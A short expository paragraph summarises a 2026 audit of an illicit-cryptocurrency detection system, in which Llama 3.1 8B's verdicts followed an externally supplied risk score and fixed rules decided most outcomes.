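Rules can also unintentionally replace the LLM's judgement. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) audited a system that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions, in which an LLM weighs the evidence alongside a risk score from another program. When the researchers raised the score from 0.10 to 0.90 without changing the evidence, the system's standard model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its verdict to match in nearly every case. These changes hardly affected the outcome, because the fixed rules let through only 32 of the model's 600 warnings, and a separate rule about known wallets decided the rest.
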